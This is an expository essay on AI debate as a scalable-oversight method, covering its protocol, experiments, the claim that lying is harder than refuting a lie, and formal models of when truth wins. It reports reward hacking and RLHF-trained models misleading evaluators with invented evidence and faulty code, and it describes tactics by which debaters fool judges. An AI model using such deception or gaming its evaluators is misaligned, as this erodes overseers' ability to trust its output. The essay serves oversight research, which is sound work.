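# Is truth easier to defend than falsehood, and can adversarial AI oversight rely on it?

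## How debate between AI systems is meant to help a weaker judge

Debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue against each other and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI system on tasks the supervisor cannot reliably check directly. They hoped that a judge who cannot tell a true answer from a false one unaided might be able to after seeing each answer attacked by an opponent as capable as its defender. This hope depends on the assumption that true claims hold up better under attack than false ones.

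### Why judges of AI output fail

Developers train AI systems partly on judgments of their output. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of this method, built with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that came closer to a backflip. From these choices the software inferred a reward function, a rule that scores any behaviour by how much the person would probably like it, and the robot practised until its scores went up. This took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. Judging the clips was easier than programming the backflip, because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code.

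Developers of language models adopted this method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some now use a second AI model as the judge, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Both methods matter most for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples.

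Training of this kind raises the judge's score, which is only the judge's opinion. In the 2017 project, a robot that should have grasped an object instead moved its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers caught this case and added thick lines to the picture to help evaluators see depth. Raising a judge's score without doing the task better is called reward hacking.

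Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers harder for people to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback and had people judge the models' answers before and after. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question about a long passage, and ten computing students had ten minutes for each program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the reading questions and by 14 on the programs, while correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned habits such as inventing supporting evidence, or writing faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests a hurried reviewer tends to write.

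In the programming half of that study, the training reward was for passing two simple tests, which stood in for human review. This makes the setup a little less natural, but the test results correlated with the evaluators' judgments almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

AI judges have the same trouble. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker, fixed model. When no opponent argued the other side, the trained model's reward kept rising while its share of correct solutions fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The researchers could see this decline only because they had the correct answers, which they had kept out of the training.

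The volume of AI output makes all of this worse. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an AI model on 372 mathematics problems, then withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Software firms have a similar problem. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at one large company, and found that AI-assisted coding had increased the burden on code reviewers. Those who also used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, funded by a seller of AI review tools. Only 26% felt very confident that they understood AI-written changes as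 thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the agents' own code.

An agent that reviews its own work gains nothing by finding fault with it. Debate adds an opponent that does.

### The protocol

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
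3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (a zero-sum game), so each system learns to raise its own chance of winning.

The judge's instructions can be as short as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". Both debaters would normally be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, as programs for Go and chess have done. Using copies also keeps the sides evenly matched; a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other could not expose. Since human time is expensive, developers can train another model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. After training, the debates are no longer necessary. A user who asks a question gets the opening answer from a model that has learned to give answers that survive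 attack.

Suppose a reviewer at an online shop has to decide whether a 3,000-line change to the payment code is safe to accept. One debater, Alice, says it is. The other, Bob, says it isn't, because a customer who presses the refund button twice could get the money twice. Alice replies that the code looks up earlier refunds before it pays. Bob objects that if two requests arrived at the same instant, the code would find no earlier refund for either and pay both. Alice says the code locks the customer's account before the lookup, so the second request has to wait, and she gives the line number. Bob says the lock comes after the lookup. They now disagree about the order of two lines, which the reviewer can check by opening the file.

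The reviewer never looked at the other 2,998 lines. Bob had a strong incentive to attack the weakest spot, so his failed attack is evidence that the rest is sound. That inference depends on Bob's ability to find the weakest spot. If he missed a worse bug elsewhere, he loses the argument about the lock and the reviewer accepts a broken change.

This is also why the rules are stricter than in a student debating contest. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another concedes the first and loses, and one exposed flaw is enough to lose, however many good points the debater made elsewhere. These rules keep a debate to a single path through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players and an idealised judge, such a path can settle questions far beyond what the judge could check alone. Code suits the method unusually well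 because a critic can often end the argument with something the judge can run. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments, a useful criticism could be a specific input on which the program went wrong.

### The central claim

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate this with a game they played informally with human debaters. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The players may say anything they like, and each may reveal one true pixel of the photograph. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing for a dog and cannot admit that, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that there ought then to be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too, and Bob needs another lie. Each lie commits him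 to further claims about the surrounding picture, any of which a single pixel might refute, while Alice only has to describe what she sees.

The honest player usually won. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the players usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar.

Informal games among colleagues are weak evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues wrote that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical matter. They hoped that, if it is true, debate would have equilibria (situations in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy) where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hoped that ordinary training methods would find those equilibria, and that the resulting systems would be about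 as capable as systems trained without safety measures. Any of these hopes could fail even if lying is harder. The paper also lists many worries, beginning with the possibility that human judges simply believe what they want to hear.

### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so Irving and colleagues built a wordless game using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier they had trained in advance to name a digit from four or six random non-black pixels, with the rest of the image hidden.

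Two players who could see the whole image then chose the pixels instead. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing a non-black pixel until the judge, a classifier, had four or six pixels. Neither player could fake a pixel. In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before play began, and the player whose digit the judge scored higher won. In a second version, the liar named no digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge's scores, so the experiment tested something close to best play and involved no learning by the debaters.

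| How often the true digit won | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar names no digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

In the bottom row, the liar's commitment left the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. That does not fully explain the result, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the image if any one of them succeeded. But the commitment also told the honest player which lie to beat, so it could pick pixels accordingly. Most of the advantage at four pixels came from the commitment. Without it, an honest player who moved first won just 51.0% of the time, barely better than random pixels.

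The lies that succeeded were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, because a 5 passes easily for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules of their game were to blame. The quickest way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, but players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player could not present this evidence.

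The experiment is a narrow test of the central claim. Every pixel was genuine, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which ones to reveal, whereas a debater using words can also make things up.

### Consultancy

Random pixels are an odd baseline for debate, because nobody trains an AI system by showing its judge random fragments of the evidence. The realistic alternative is a single debater. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with this alternative, called consultancy. One expert argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask questions. The expert has an even chance of being assigned the right or the wrong answer.

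The questions were about short stories that the experts had read and the judges had not. The consultant got twice as much space as each debater, so that rounds in both formats contained the same amount of argument and quotation, and the main difference was whether the expert had an opponent. With human experts, judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies.

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a person who knows less faces one expert who may be unreliable. RLHF might produce a misleading expert by accident, while consultancy does so on purpose half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday chatbot use is similar, since one model gives an answer and a person decides whether to accept it.

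Because the consultant is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, a judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%. A more convincing consultant can therefore push a judge's accuracy down towards chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and were right less often. Debate's advantage over this baseline may therefore come partly from the baseline lowering the judge's accuracy.

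Elasky and colleagues compare debate with open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it is too, so debate has much less room to improve accuracy than when a coin toss decides which answer the model defends. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for a model that is mostly right and argues for the answer it found. The coin toss is closer to the case of a model that has learned to mislead its judge, as in Wen and colleagues' study.

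## What "truth is easier to defend" claims, premise by premise

People have held for centuries that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, but they have not all meant the same thing by it. A claim can have any of four properties that are easy to confuse:

- It is *true* if things are as it describes them.
- It is *persuasive* if it can move a judge towards accepting it, whether or not it is true.
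- It is *demonstrable* if someone can prove it to the people present by standards they already share. (Psychologists who study group problem-solving split this into four conditions.)
- It is *defensible* if it can keep a given judge's assent against the best available attack, within the limits of the exchange.

Debate only needs true claims to be easier to defend than false ones. True claims can sound less convincing at first, and nobody has to prove them outright.

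### How the four come apart

A claim can be true even when the debater defending it has no evidence to offer. As Irving and colleagues point out, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

True answers were sometimes less persuasive than false ones in an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Judges read AI-written debates about little-known scientific and technical developments, and some of them then discussed the question in panels. In panels of similar judges, minority members with the right answer were more likely to abandon it than those with a wrong answer were to correct it. This happened even when the members who were right had been more confident beforehand. The effect reversed in diverse panels, so the experiment doesn't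 show that falsehood generally persuades better.

Irving and colleagues give an example of a persuasive claim that is hard to defend. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice mentions that the judge's passport won't arrive in time.

False claims can be defensible. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people at OpenAI about physics puzzles, including one about how far water squirts from two pipes. A researcher playing both sides was sure the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She could still argue from Bernoulli's principle (faster-moving fluid has lower pressure) that one pipe squirted farther, and she couldn't find the mistake in her argument.

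A demonstration can also fail to persuade. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who narrow a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never seen these terms can still check that the conclusion follows from three statements both debaters accept. This counts as a proof by the judge's own standards of logic, but they expected it to leave readers uneasy.

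Finally, a claim can be defensible even if it can't be proved. In the cat-or-dog game, Alice can't prove that the photograph shows a cat by revealing her one pixel, but she can state the colour of as many pixels as she likes. If she got one wrong, Bob could win by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, the judge can believe her.

How easy a claim is to defend depends on who judges it, who attacks it and how long they have. Bob answers the passport problem by saying that an expedited passport takes two weeks. A judge who stops listening after two statements picks Bali, one who stops after three picks Alaska, and one who stops after four picks Bali again. A better physicist might have found the mistake in the argument about the pipes. A true argument can also fail because it uses a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. To test the claim that truth is easier to defend, we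 have to specify the judge, the opponent and the time limit.

### Aristotle, Milton and Mill

Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* that what is true and better is by nature easier to prove and more likely to persuade. He added that when a decision goes wrong, the advocates of the true side have themselves to blame. This makes his claim hard to test, since any defeat of the truth can be blamed on bad advocacy. He also conceded that even a speaker with the most exact knowledge cannot teach some audiences, and has to argue with them from what people generally accept.

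Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) argued against a law that required a licence to print a book. He asked, "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" A few paragraphs later he granted that truth can at first look "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors". So he thought truth could be defended even though it is often unpersuasive at first, which is close to the hope behind AI debate. His claim applies only to a free and open encounter, and he gave no rules for one.

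John Stuart Mill was less hopeful in *On Liberty* (1859). Samuel Johnson had held that persecution is an ordeal which truth always survives. Mill replied that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities had put it down each time. He called it "idle sentimentality" to think that truth has an inherent power against "the dungeon and the stake". He thought truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it, until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it.

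Persecution is different from debate, and Mill strongly believed in open argument. But the advantage he granted truth takes centuries and many attempts to appear, while an AI debate lasts minutes and its verdict may go straight into training. He also thought that in mathematics "all the argument is on one side", but that in morals or politics three-quarters of the case for an opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour its rivals, so a true opinion needs a good defence as well as good evidence.

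### The argument in five premises

The case for debate needs more than a general faith in truth. It needs all of the following:

1. A false answer contains a flaw.
2. An opponent can find the flaw at reasonable cost.
3. The opponent can show it to the judge within the debate.
4. The judge accepts real flaws and rejects spurious objections, meaning objections to a true claim that sound like real flaws.
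5. Training to win strengthens honest play more than dishonest play.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make a similar argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They sketch how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant trained by debate won't sabotage the research it is used for. They assume that the debate rules defeat obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find with reasonable effort (premise 2). They also assume that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough (premise 4) and that the models don't avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward (premise 5). They do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

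They avoid some of the trouble with premise 1 by restricting the assistant to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding any that involve a value judgment.

### Does a false answer always contain a flaw?

Debate works by narrowing a dispute to one small part, so it assumes that a false answer has a flaw in some particular place. Three kinds of question make that assumption doubtful.

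Two debaters may agree on every fact and still disagree about values, such as whether a doctor should break a promise to a patient in order to obey the law. If one of them is wrong, it is unclear what the other could point to as evidence. Many practical questions are only partly about values. Choosing a holiday is a matter of taste, but the objection to Bali was about passports, which is a matter of fact.

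One could define the right answer as the answer the judge would favour after hearing every relevant argument. A wrong answer would then have a flaw by definition, because some argument would turn the judge against it. But with this definition, debate could no longer correct a judge whose values are faulty. Irving and colleagues asked whether people can be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments, and left the question to experiment.

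*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes debates on 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. Four models argued both sides before a weaker model told to be objective. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. Some positions may also be easier to defend, and without right answers it is hard to tell which explanation is correct. Kenton and colleagues, whose experiments used mathematics, warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell flattering or plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

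Vague claims cause a different problem. Barnes and colleagues used a puzzle about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, floating in a tub. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent denies that the displacement increases, the debater can say that "the iceberg" means the remaining ice, which does sink lower. If the opponent denies that the water would spill, the debater can say that the phrase means the ice and air together, whose displacement would have to rise for the water to spill. Each step is true or valid on some reading of "the iceberg", but no single reading supports both.

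The judge can't simply penalise vagueness, because the honest debater is limited to the same few hundred characters and will be vague too. Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. That copy can't tailor its answers to later arguments. The opponent must then either stick to one meaning, which exposes the bad step, or give inconsistent answers that the honest debater can quote. Cross-examination seemed promising in several practice cases, though they thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still get round it.

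They encountered a related trick in which every statement was true. The dishonest debater broke the problem down in a wrong and misleading way, then made correct claims within that breakdown. An opponent who checks the claims one at a time will find no false ones.

Wrong probabilities are hard to refute for much the same reason. If someone puts the chance of a flood at 70% when the evidence supports 20%, neither a flood nor a dry winter refutes the forecast. The opponent has to attack the reasoning, which may combine many weak clues. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack any point stated too confidently.

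That helps with large exaggerations more than with small ones. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and ten independent clues each multiply the odds in its favour by 1.2, which brings them to about 6 to 1, or 86%. A debater who exaggerates each clue to 1.5 gets about 58 to 1, or 98%. If the opponent corrects one clue, the probability is still about 98%. Under the rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate, the opponent should still win, but only if the judge counts 1.5 instead of 1.2 as a flaw, and honest estimates are often off by that much.

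Irving and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a debater simulates a random process. Say a shop's sales are equally likely to rise or fall each day, and the debater picks a rise for all twenty days. No single day looks suspicious, although the chance of twenty rises in a row is about one in a million. Every other exact sequence is just as unlikely, so the opponent needs a summary that shows the manipulation, such as the number of rises. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a summary exists in general.

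So premise 1 is safest for factual questions whose terms have a fixed meaning. Good rules can extend it by making debaters commit to a definition or a level of confidence. Such commitments can matter a great deal, as they did in the digit experiment when the liar had to name a digit first.

### Finding the flaw and showing it

Premises 2 and 3 can fail separately. The researcher with the two pipes couldn't find the flaw, so she had nothing to show. In other debates the honest side knew where the problem was but couldn't get the judge to look at it.

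Barnes and colleagues describe a debater who asked whether the water level would stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. The opponent pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and asked a new question. Exchanges like this took up the debate, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, the method didn't work reliably. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

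These were early, loosely structured debates, and the failures led to stricter rules. In the revised version, the debaters pick one disputed objection and spend the next round on that alone, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the final round. This makes it harder to change the subject, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a few short statements, which exposed the problem with vague wording.

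### Real flaws and spurious objections

Irving and colleagues' slogan, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, is about attacks on false claims, while premise 4 also covers attacks on true ones.

Suppose an AI system gives equal numbers of true and false answers, and an opponent objects to every one. Let *h* be the share of false answers for which the judge upholds the objection, and *f* the share of true answers for which the judge does so. The judge is right about a fraction *h* of the false answers and 1 − *f* of the true ones, so

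accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

If *h* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2, the judge is right 80% of the time. If both are 0.8, refuting a lie still works 80% of the time, which fits the slogan, but the judge is right only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

A defender of the slogan could reply that a spurious objection is itself a lie, so the honest debater can refute it in turn. The game should work this way with best play, and the reply is fair when the objection is a false statement about something the judge can check. But an objection can mislead without containing anything false. In the payment-code example, even if the change is safe, Bob could truthfully point out that the shop has had trouble with double refunds before and that nobody has tested the change under heavy traffic.

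The reply also assumes that the honest debater gets to answer. When debaters took turns in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker's last statement went unanswered, and the judge clearly favoured that speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Carro and colleagues also point out that a debater defending a false claim isn't necessarily lying, since it may believe the claim. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. The researchers count this as support for the slogan, but the effect favours true claims only where the models' beliefs are correct.

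A judge can't expect debaters to hold back weak objections, either. Barnes and colleagues note that a debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with a better chance than that.

The formula also shows how the premises combine. Let *p* be the chance that the opponent finds a real flaw in a false answer and manages to show it (premises 2 and 3). Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a real flaw, and *s* the chance that the judge accepts a spurious objection. Assume that the opponent falls back on a spurious objection when it has nothing better, that these work equally well against true and false answers, and that true answers come with no real flaws. Then *h* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*s* and *f* = *s*, which gives

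accuracy = 1/2 + *p*(*a* − *s*)/2.

If a critic finds and shows only half of the flaws, and the judge accepts 90% of real flaws and 10% of spurious objections, accuracy is 70%. Accuracy is also 70% if the critic finds and shows every flaw but the judge, still accepting 90% of real flaws, accepts half of the spurious objections. A better critic is therefore of limited use when the judge often accepts spurious objections, and doesn't help at all when the judge accepts them as often as real flaws.

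In practice, a debater arguing for a true answer can still make mistakes, such as citing the wrong line of code. Irving and colleagues considered using a different debater for each statement, so that no debater would have a motive to defend an earlier mistake.

Little is known about what helps judges keep *s* low. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges could explain their verdicts in their own words, and those who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be right more often. This is only weak evidence, because the sample was small and some cases were harder than others.

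Few developers would deploy a system that is wrong half the time, and false alarms matter more as the system improves. If 90% of its answers are true, a judge with *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2 is still right 80% of the time, but a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. To beat 90%, a judge needs an *h* more than nine times its *f*.

Debate could still be useful for training such a system. A true answer survives with probability 1 − *f* and a false one with probability 1 − *h*, so answering truthfully raises the system's chance of surviving the debate by *h* − *f*, no matter how often it is already right. If the judge accepted every answer, truthful answers would have no such advantage.

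### What training has to do

Premise 5 is needed because *h* and *f* change as the debaters learn. Critics who get better at finding real flaws raise *h*, which increases the advantage of honesty, but that gain shrinks if they also get better at spurious objections, which raises *f*. Training can even produce critics who win almost every debate, whatever they attack.

Kenton and colleagues think that when one debater has given a flawed solution, it is considerably harder for the other to learn to convince the judge of the true solution than to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. Debate is meant to get critics to point out mistakes, but a critic earns the same reward for exploiting a blind spot.

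Irving and colleagues also suggested that training might go in circles. Both debaters would learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, lose the ability to expose them. One debater would then go back to lying and win for a while. Barnes and colleagues add that a judge might reliably prefer complete honesty to dishonesty without preferring a slightly dishonest debater to a very dishonest one. Honesty would then be the best strategy, but a model that starts out dishonest would get no reward for becoming somewhat more honest.

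## Which questions let the true answer win a debate of limited length

The third premise was that an opponent who has found a flaw can show it to the judge before the debate ends. The honest side can run out of time even when both debaters know everything and the judge reasons well. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) isolated this problem by building a mathematical model of debate in which nobody has a reason to lie, and worked out when the true answer wins.

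### A debate made only of facts

The debate game is a formal version of Irving and colleagues' protocol. Both debaters see the true state of the world and choose their answers without seeing each other's. The judge may check one thing directly before picking a winner. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the true one. A debate is truth-promoting if, in every possible state of the world, its error is zero whenever both sides play as well as they can.

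Feature debate is a simple version of this game. The world is a long list of facts ("features"), like the pixels in the digit experiment, and the answer is a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. In each round, each debater makes one argument, which reveals one fact. The debate ends after *N* rounds, when the judge has seen 2*N* facts. A debater does well if its answer is closer than its opponent's to the judge's final belief. Lying doesn't help a debater, because the opponent can point out a false statement and the judge can check it.

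The judge begins with the correct probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact. Its one mistake is to treat the facts as if they had turned up by chance, so it draws no conclusion from what a debater chose to reveal or leave out.

In this model, *N* rounds are enough for any question that depends on *N* facts. With *N* turns, each debater can reveal all the relevant facts, whatever the opponent does. The judge then knows the true answer, so the best opening move is to give it.

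The guarantee disappears if the answer depends on one more fact than the debate has rounds. Suppose a warehouse has eleven fire doors, all of which open, and Alice and Bob have ten rounds to debate whether they all do. Alice shows that ten doors open, while Bob, who says that at least one is stuck, reveals irrelevant facts. If doors fail independently, the judge's final belief that Alice is right equals the chance that the eleventh door opens. If half of all such doors work, that belief is 50%. If only one in a hundred works, it is 1%, and Bob wins easily although he is wrong. Kovařík and Carey reach the largest possible error, 1, by making each fact so improbable beforehand that the judge gives the unrevealed one no chance.

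### Questions that are hard to debate

The question about the fire doors is what Kovařík and Carey call unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. The imbalance comes from the claim's logical form. One stuck door refutes the claim that all the doors open, so the honest side needs only a short argument when an "all" claim is false but a long one when it is true. For "some" claims it is the reverse. One stuck door proves that some door is stuck, but if the claim is false, the honest side has to go through all eleven doors to refute it.

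Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends partly on the lie. One bug is enough to refute a false claim that a program has no bugs, but a false claim that it has a bug in some unspecified place is much harder to refute.

An exclusive-or question asks whether the number of facts of some kind is odd. For example, a hall light with twenty switches, each of which reverses it, might be on when an odd number of switches are up. If each switch is as likely to be up as down, a judge who hasn't seen all twenty still puts the chance that the light is on at one half. Either debater can keep the judge there by revealing nothing relevant, unless the other has enough turns to reveal all twenty switches alone. The best answer for both debaters is then "one half", which is always wrong by a half because the true answer is either 0 (off) or 1 (on).

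A small change makes the judge overconfident instead of undecided. Suppose each switch is up only one time in a thousand, but today all twenty are up. The judge starts about 98% sure that the light is off. When a debater reveals a raised switch, the judge becomes about 98% sure that the light is on, because another raised switch seems unlikely. The next raised switch reverses the belief again. In a nine-round debate, whoever speaks last can always leave the judge confident in their own answer.

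Distracting arguments make otherwise easy questions harder to settle in a short debate. Suppose Alice defends the true claim that a batch of vaccine is safe. Bob points out, truthfully, that the freezer failed one night. The judge's confidence drops sharply, and Alice has to use a turn to show that staff had moved the vaccine the day before. Both events were improbable, so neither affected the judge's belief before Bob mentioned the freezer. If there were ten such incidents and each took three facts to explain, Alice would need thirty turns to answer them. Since everything Bob said was true, a penalty for lying would not stop him.

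In the accuracy formula given earlier, a distraction that Alice has no time to answer raises *s*, the judge's chance of accepting a spurious objection. The judge in this example stops listening before it hears her reply, but makes no error of reasoning.

### Many weak reasons against a few strong ones

Most practical questions are less brittle than these. Someone choosing a car weighs separate reasons on each side, and one missing reason rarely reverses the choice. Kovařík and Carey model this as independent evidence. The facts are independent once the true answer is fixed, and each has a strength:

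strength = ln [ P(fact if the answer is yes) / P(fact if the answer is no) ].

The judge's belief, written as log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of "yes"), is the starting log-odds plus the strengths of all the facts revealed. Facts that favour "no" have negative strengths. A strength of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, a strength of 2 by about 7.4 and a strength of 3 by about 20. Each debater does best by revealing its strongest facts, and the order of speaking makes no difference.

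Suppose the judge starts at even odds. The true answer has one reason of strength 2 and eight of strength 1, for a total of 10. The false answer has two reasons of strength 3, for a total of 6. A judge who heard every reason would reach +4, or 98% confidence in the true answer. If each side can present only two reasons, the true side's best total is 2 + 1 = 3 and the false side's is 3 + 3 = 6, so the judge reaches −3, or 5% confidence in the true answer.

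| Arguments per side | True side | False side | Log-odds | Belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 5% |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 12% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 73% |
| 9 | 10 | 6 | +4 | 98% |

From the third round on, the false side has no relevant facts left and fills its turns with irrelevant ones. The true side needs six rounds to pull ahead. A slightly longer debate isn't always better, because adding a second round makes the judge's belief less accurate.

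The judge's error in log-odds is the difference between the total strength of the reasons each side has left unsaid. After two rounds, the true side has seven reasons of strength 1 left and the false side has none, which explains the gap of 7 between −3 and +4. A short debate therefore works well when neither side has much left to say, or when both have about the same amount left. It works badly when a true claim rests on many modest studies and the other side has two strong ones.

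The judge can sometimes tell that it has stopped too early. If debaters present their strongest reasons first, none of a side's remaining reasons can be stronger than the last one it gave. Judges seldom know how many facts matter, but one who knew that eleven did would see after two rounds that seven were missing, and that those seven would reverse the verdict if they all favoured Alice at strength 1.

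Short debates are also fairly safe when later facts quickly become less important. Suppose the first fact can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error is then at most 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/32 after 25, even if each argument reveals only one binary digit of a fact.

### The last speaker's advantage

The example of the light with rarely raised switches suggests a test for debates that are going wrong. The test compares the judge's final belief under best play when one side speaks last with the final belief when the other side does. If the two beliefs are 30% and 70%, at least one of them is 20 points or more from the truth, whatever the truth is. In general, a gap of δ means a worst-case error of at least δ/2. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest the heuristic that a debate is probably far from truth-promoting if reversing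 the order of speaking makes a large difference.

This test is useful for scalable oversight because people can run it without knowing the right answer. Carro and colleagues found a strong advantage for the second speaker in their 2025 debates, which is a bad sign by this standard. However, the mathematical result assumes a judge who updates correctly, and their judge was a language model that may simply have favoured whatever it read last.

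The test can identify some bad debates, but others pass it. In the fire door example, and in the example with two strong reasons against nine weaker ones, the judge reaches the same wrong belief whoever speaks last.

### What a judge can infer from silence

A human judge in the fire-door debate would probably notice that Bob spent ten rounds on the car park. If Bob had known of a stuck door, he would have shown it and won, so his silence about the doors is good evidence that they all open. The judge in feature debate ignores this evidence.

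Economists have studied judges who do draw this inference. In their models of disclosure, speakers can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and a sceptical judge assumes that anything missing is unfavourable. Suppose restaurants can either display or hide their hygiene grades. Those with the top grade display it, so customers infer that a restaurant without a sign has a lower grade. Restaurants with the second-best grade then have a reason to display theirs, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this process unravelling, and it doesn't require an opponent.

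In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked what competition between speakers adds when their information is verifiable. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the speakers want, but it is not generally enough if the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge. When the speakers' interests are sharply opposed, the decision-maker needs less knowledge and sophistication.

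Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, state the condition for full disclosure more plainly. The public learns the truth if, whatever it is, at least one informed party wants the public to believe it and the public sees every party's report. A debate between a true and a false answer always meets the first requirement, because one debater gains from the truth. The second is harder to meet when the judge hears only a few arguments.

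Opposed interests also aren't enough if each side can speak only about itself. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the example of two drug companies that must each decide whether to publish full evidence on their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective, and half the customers will buy whichever drug looks better. A company that publishes alone will probably lose those customers, so neither publishes, although both would sell more if both did. If each company could also publish evidence on its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. AI debate gives both sides this power, since either can attack the other's answer. But Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages, and Bob did roughly that with the freezer.

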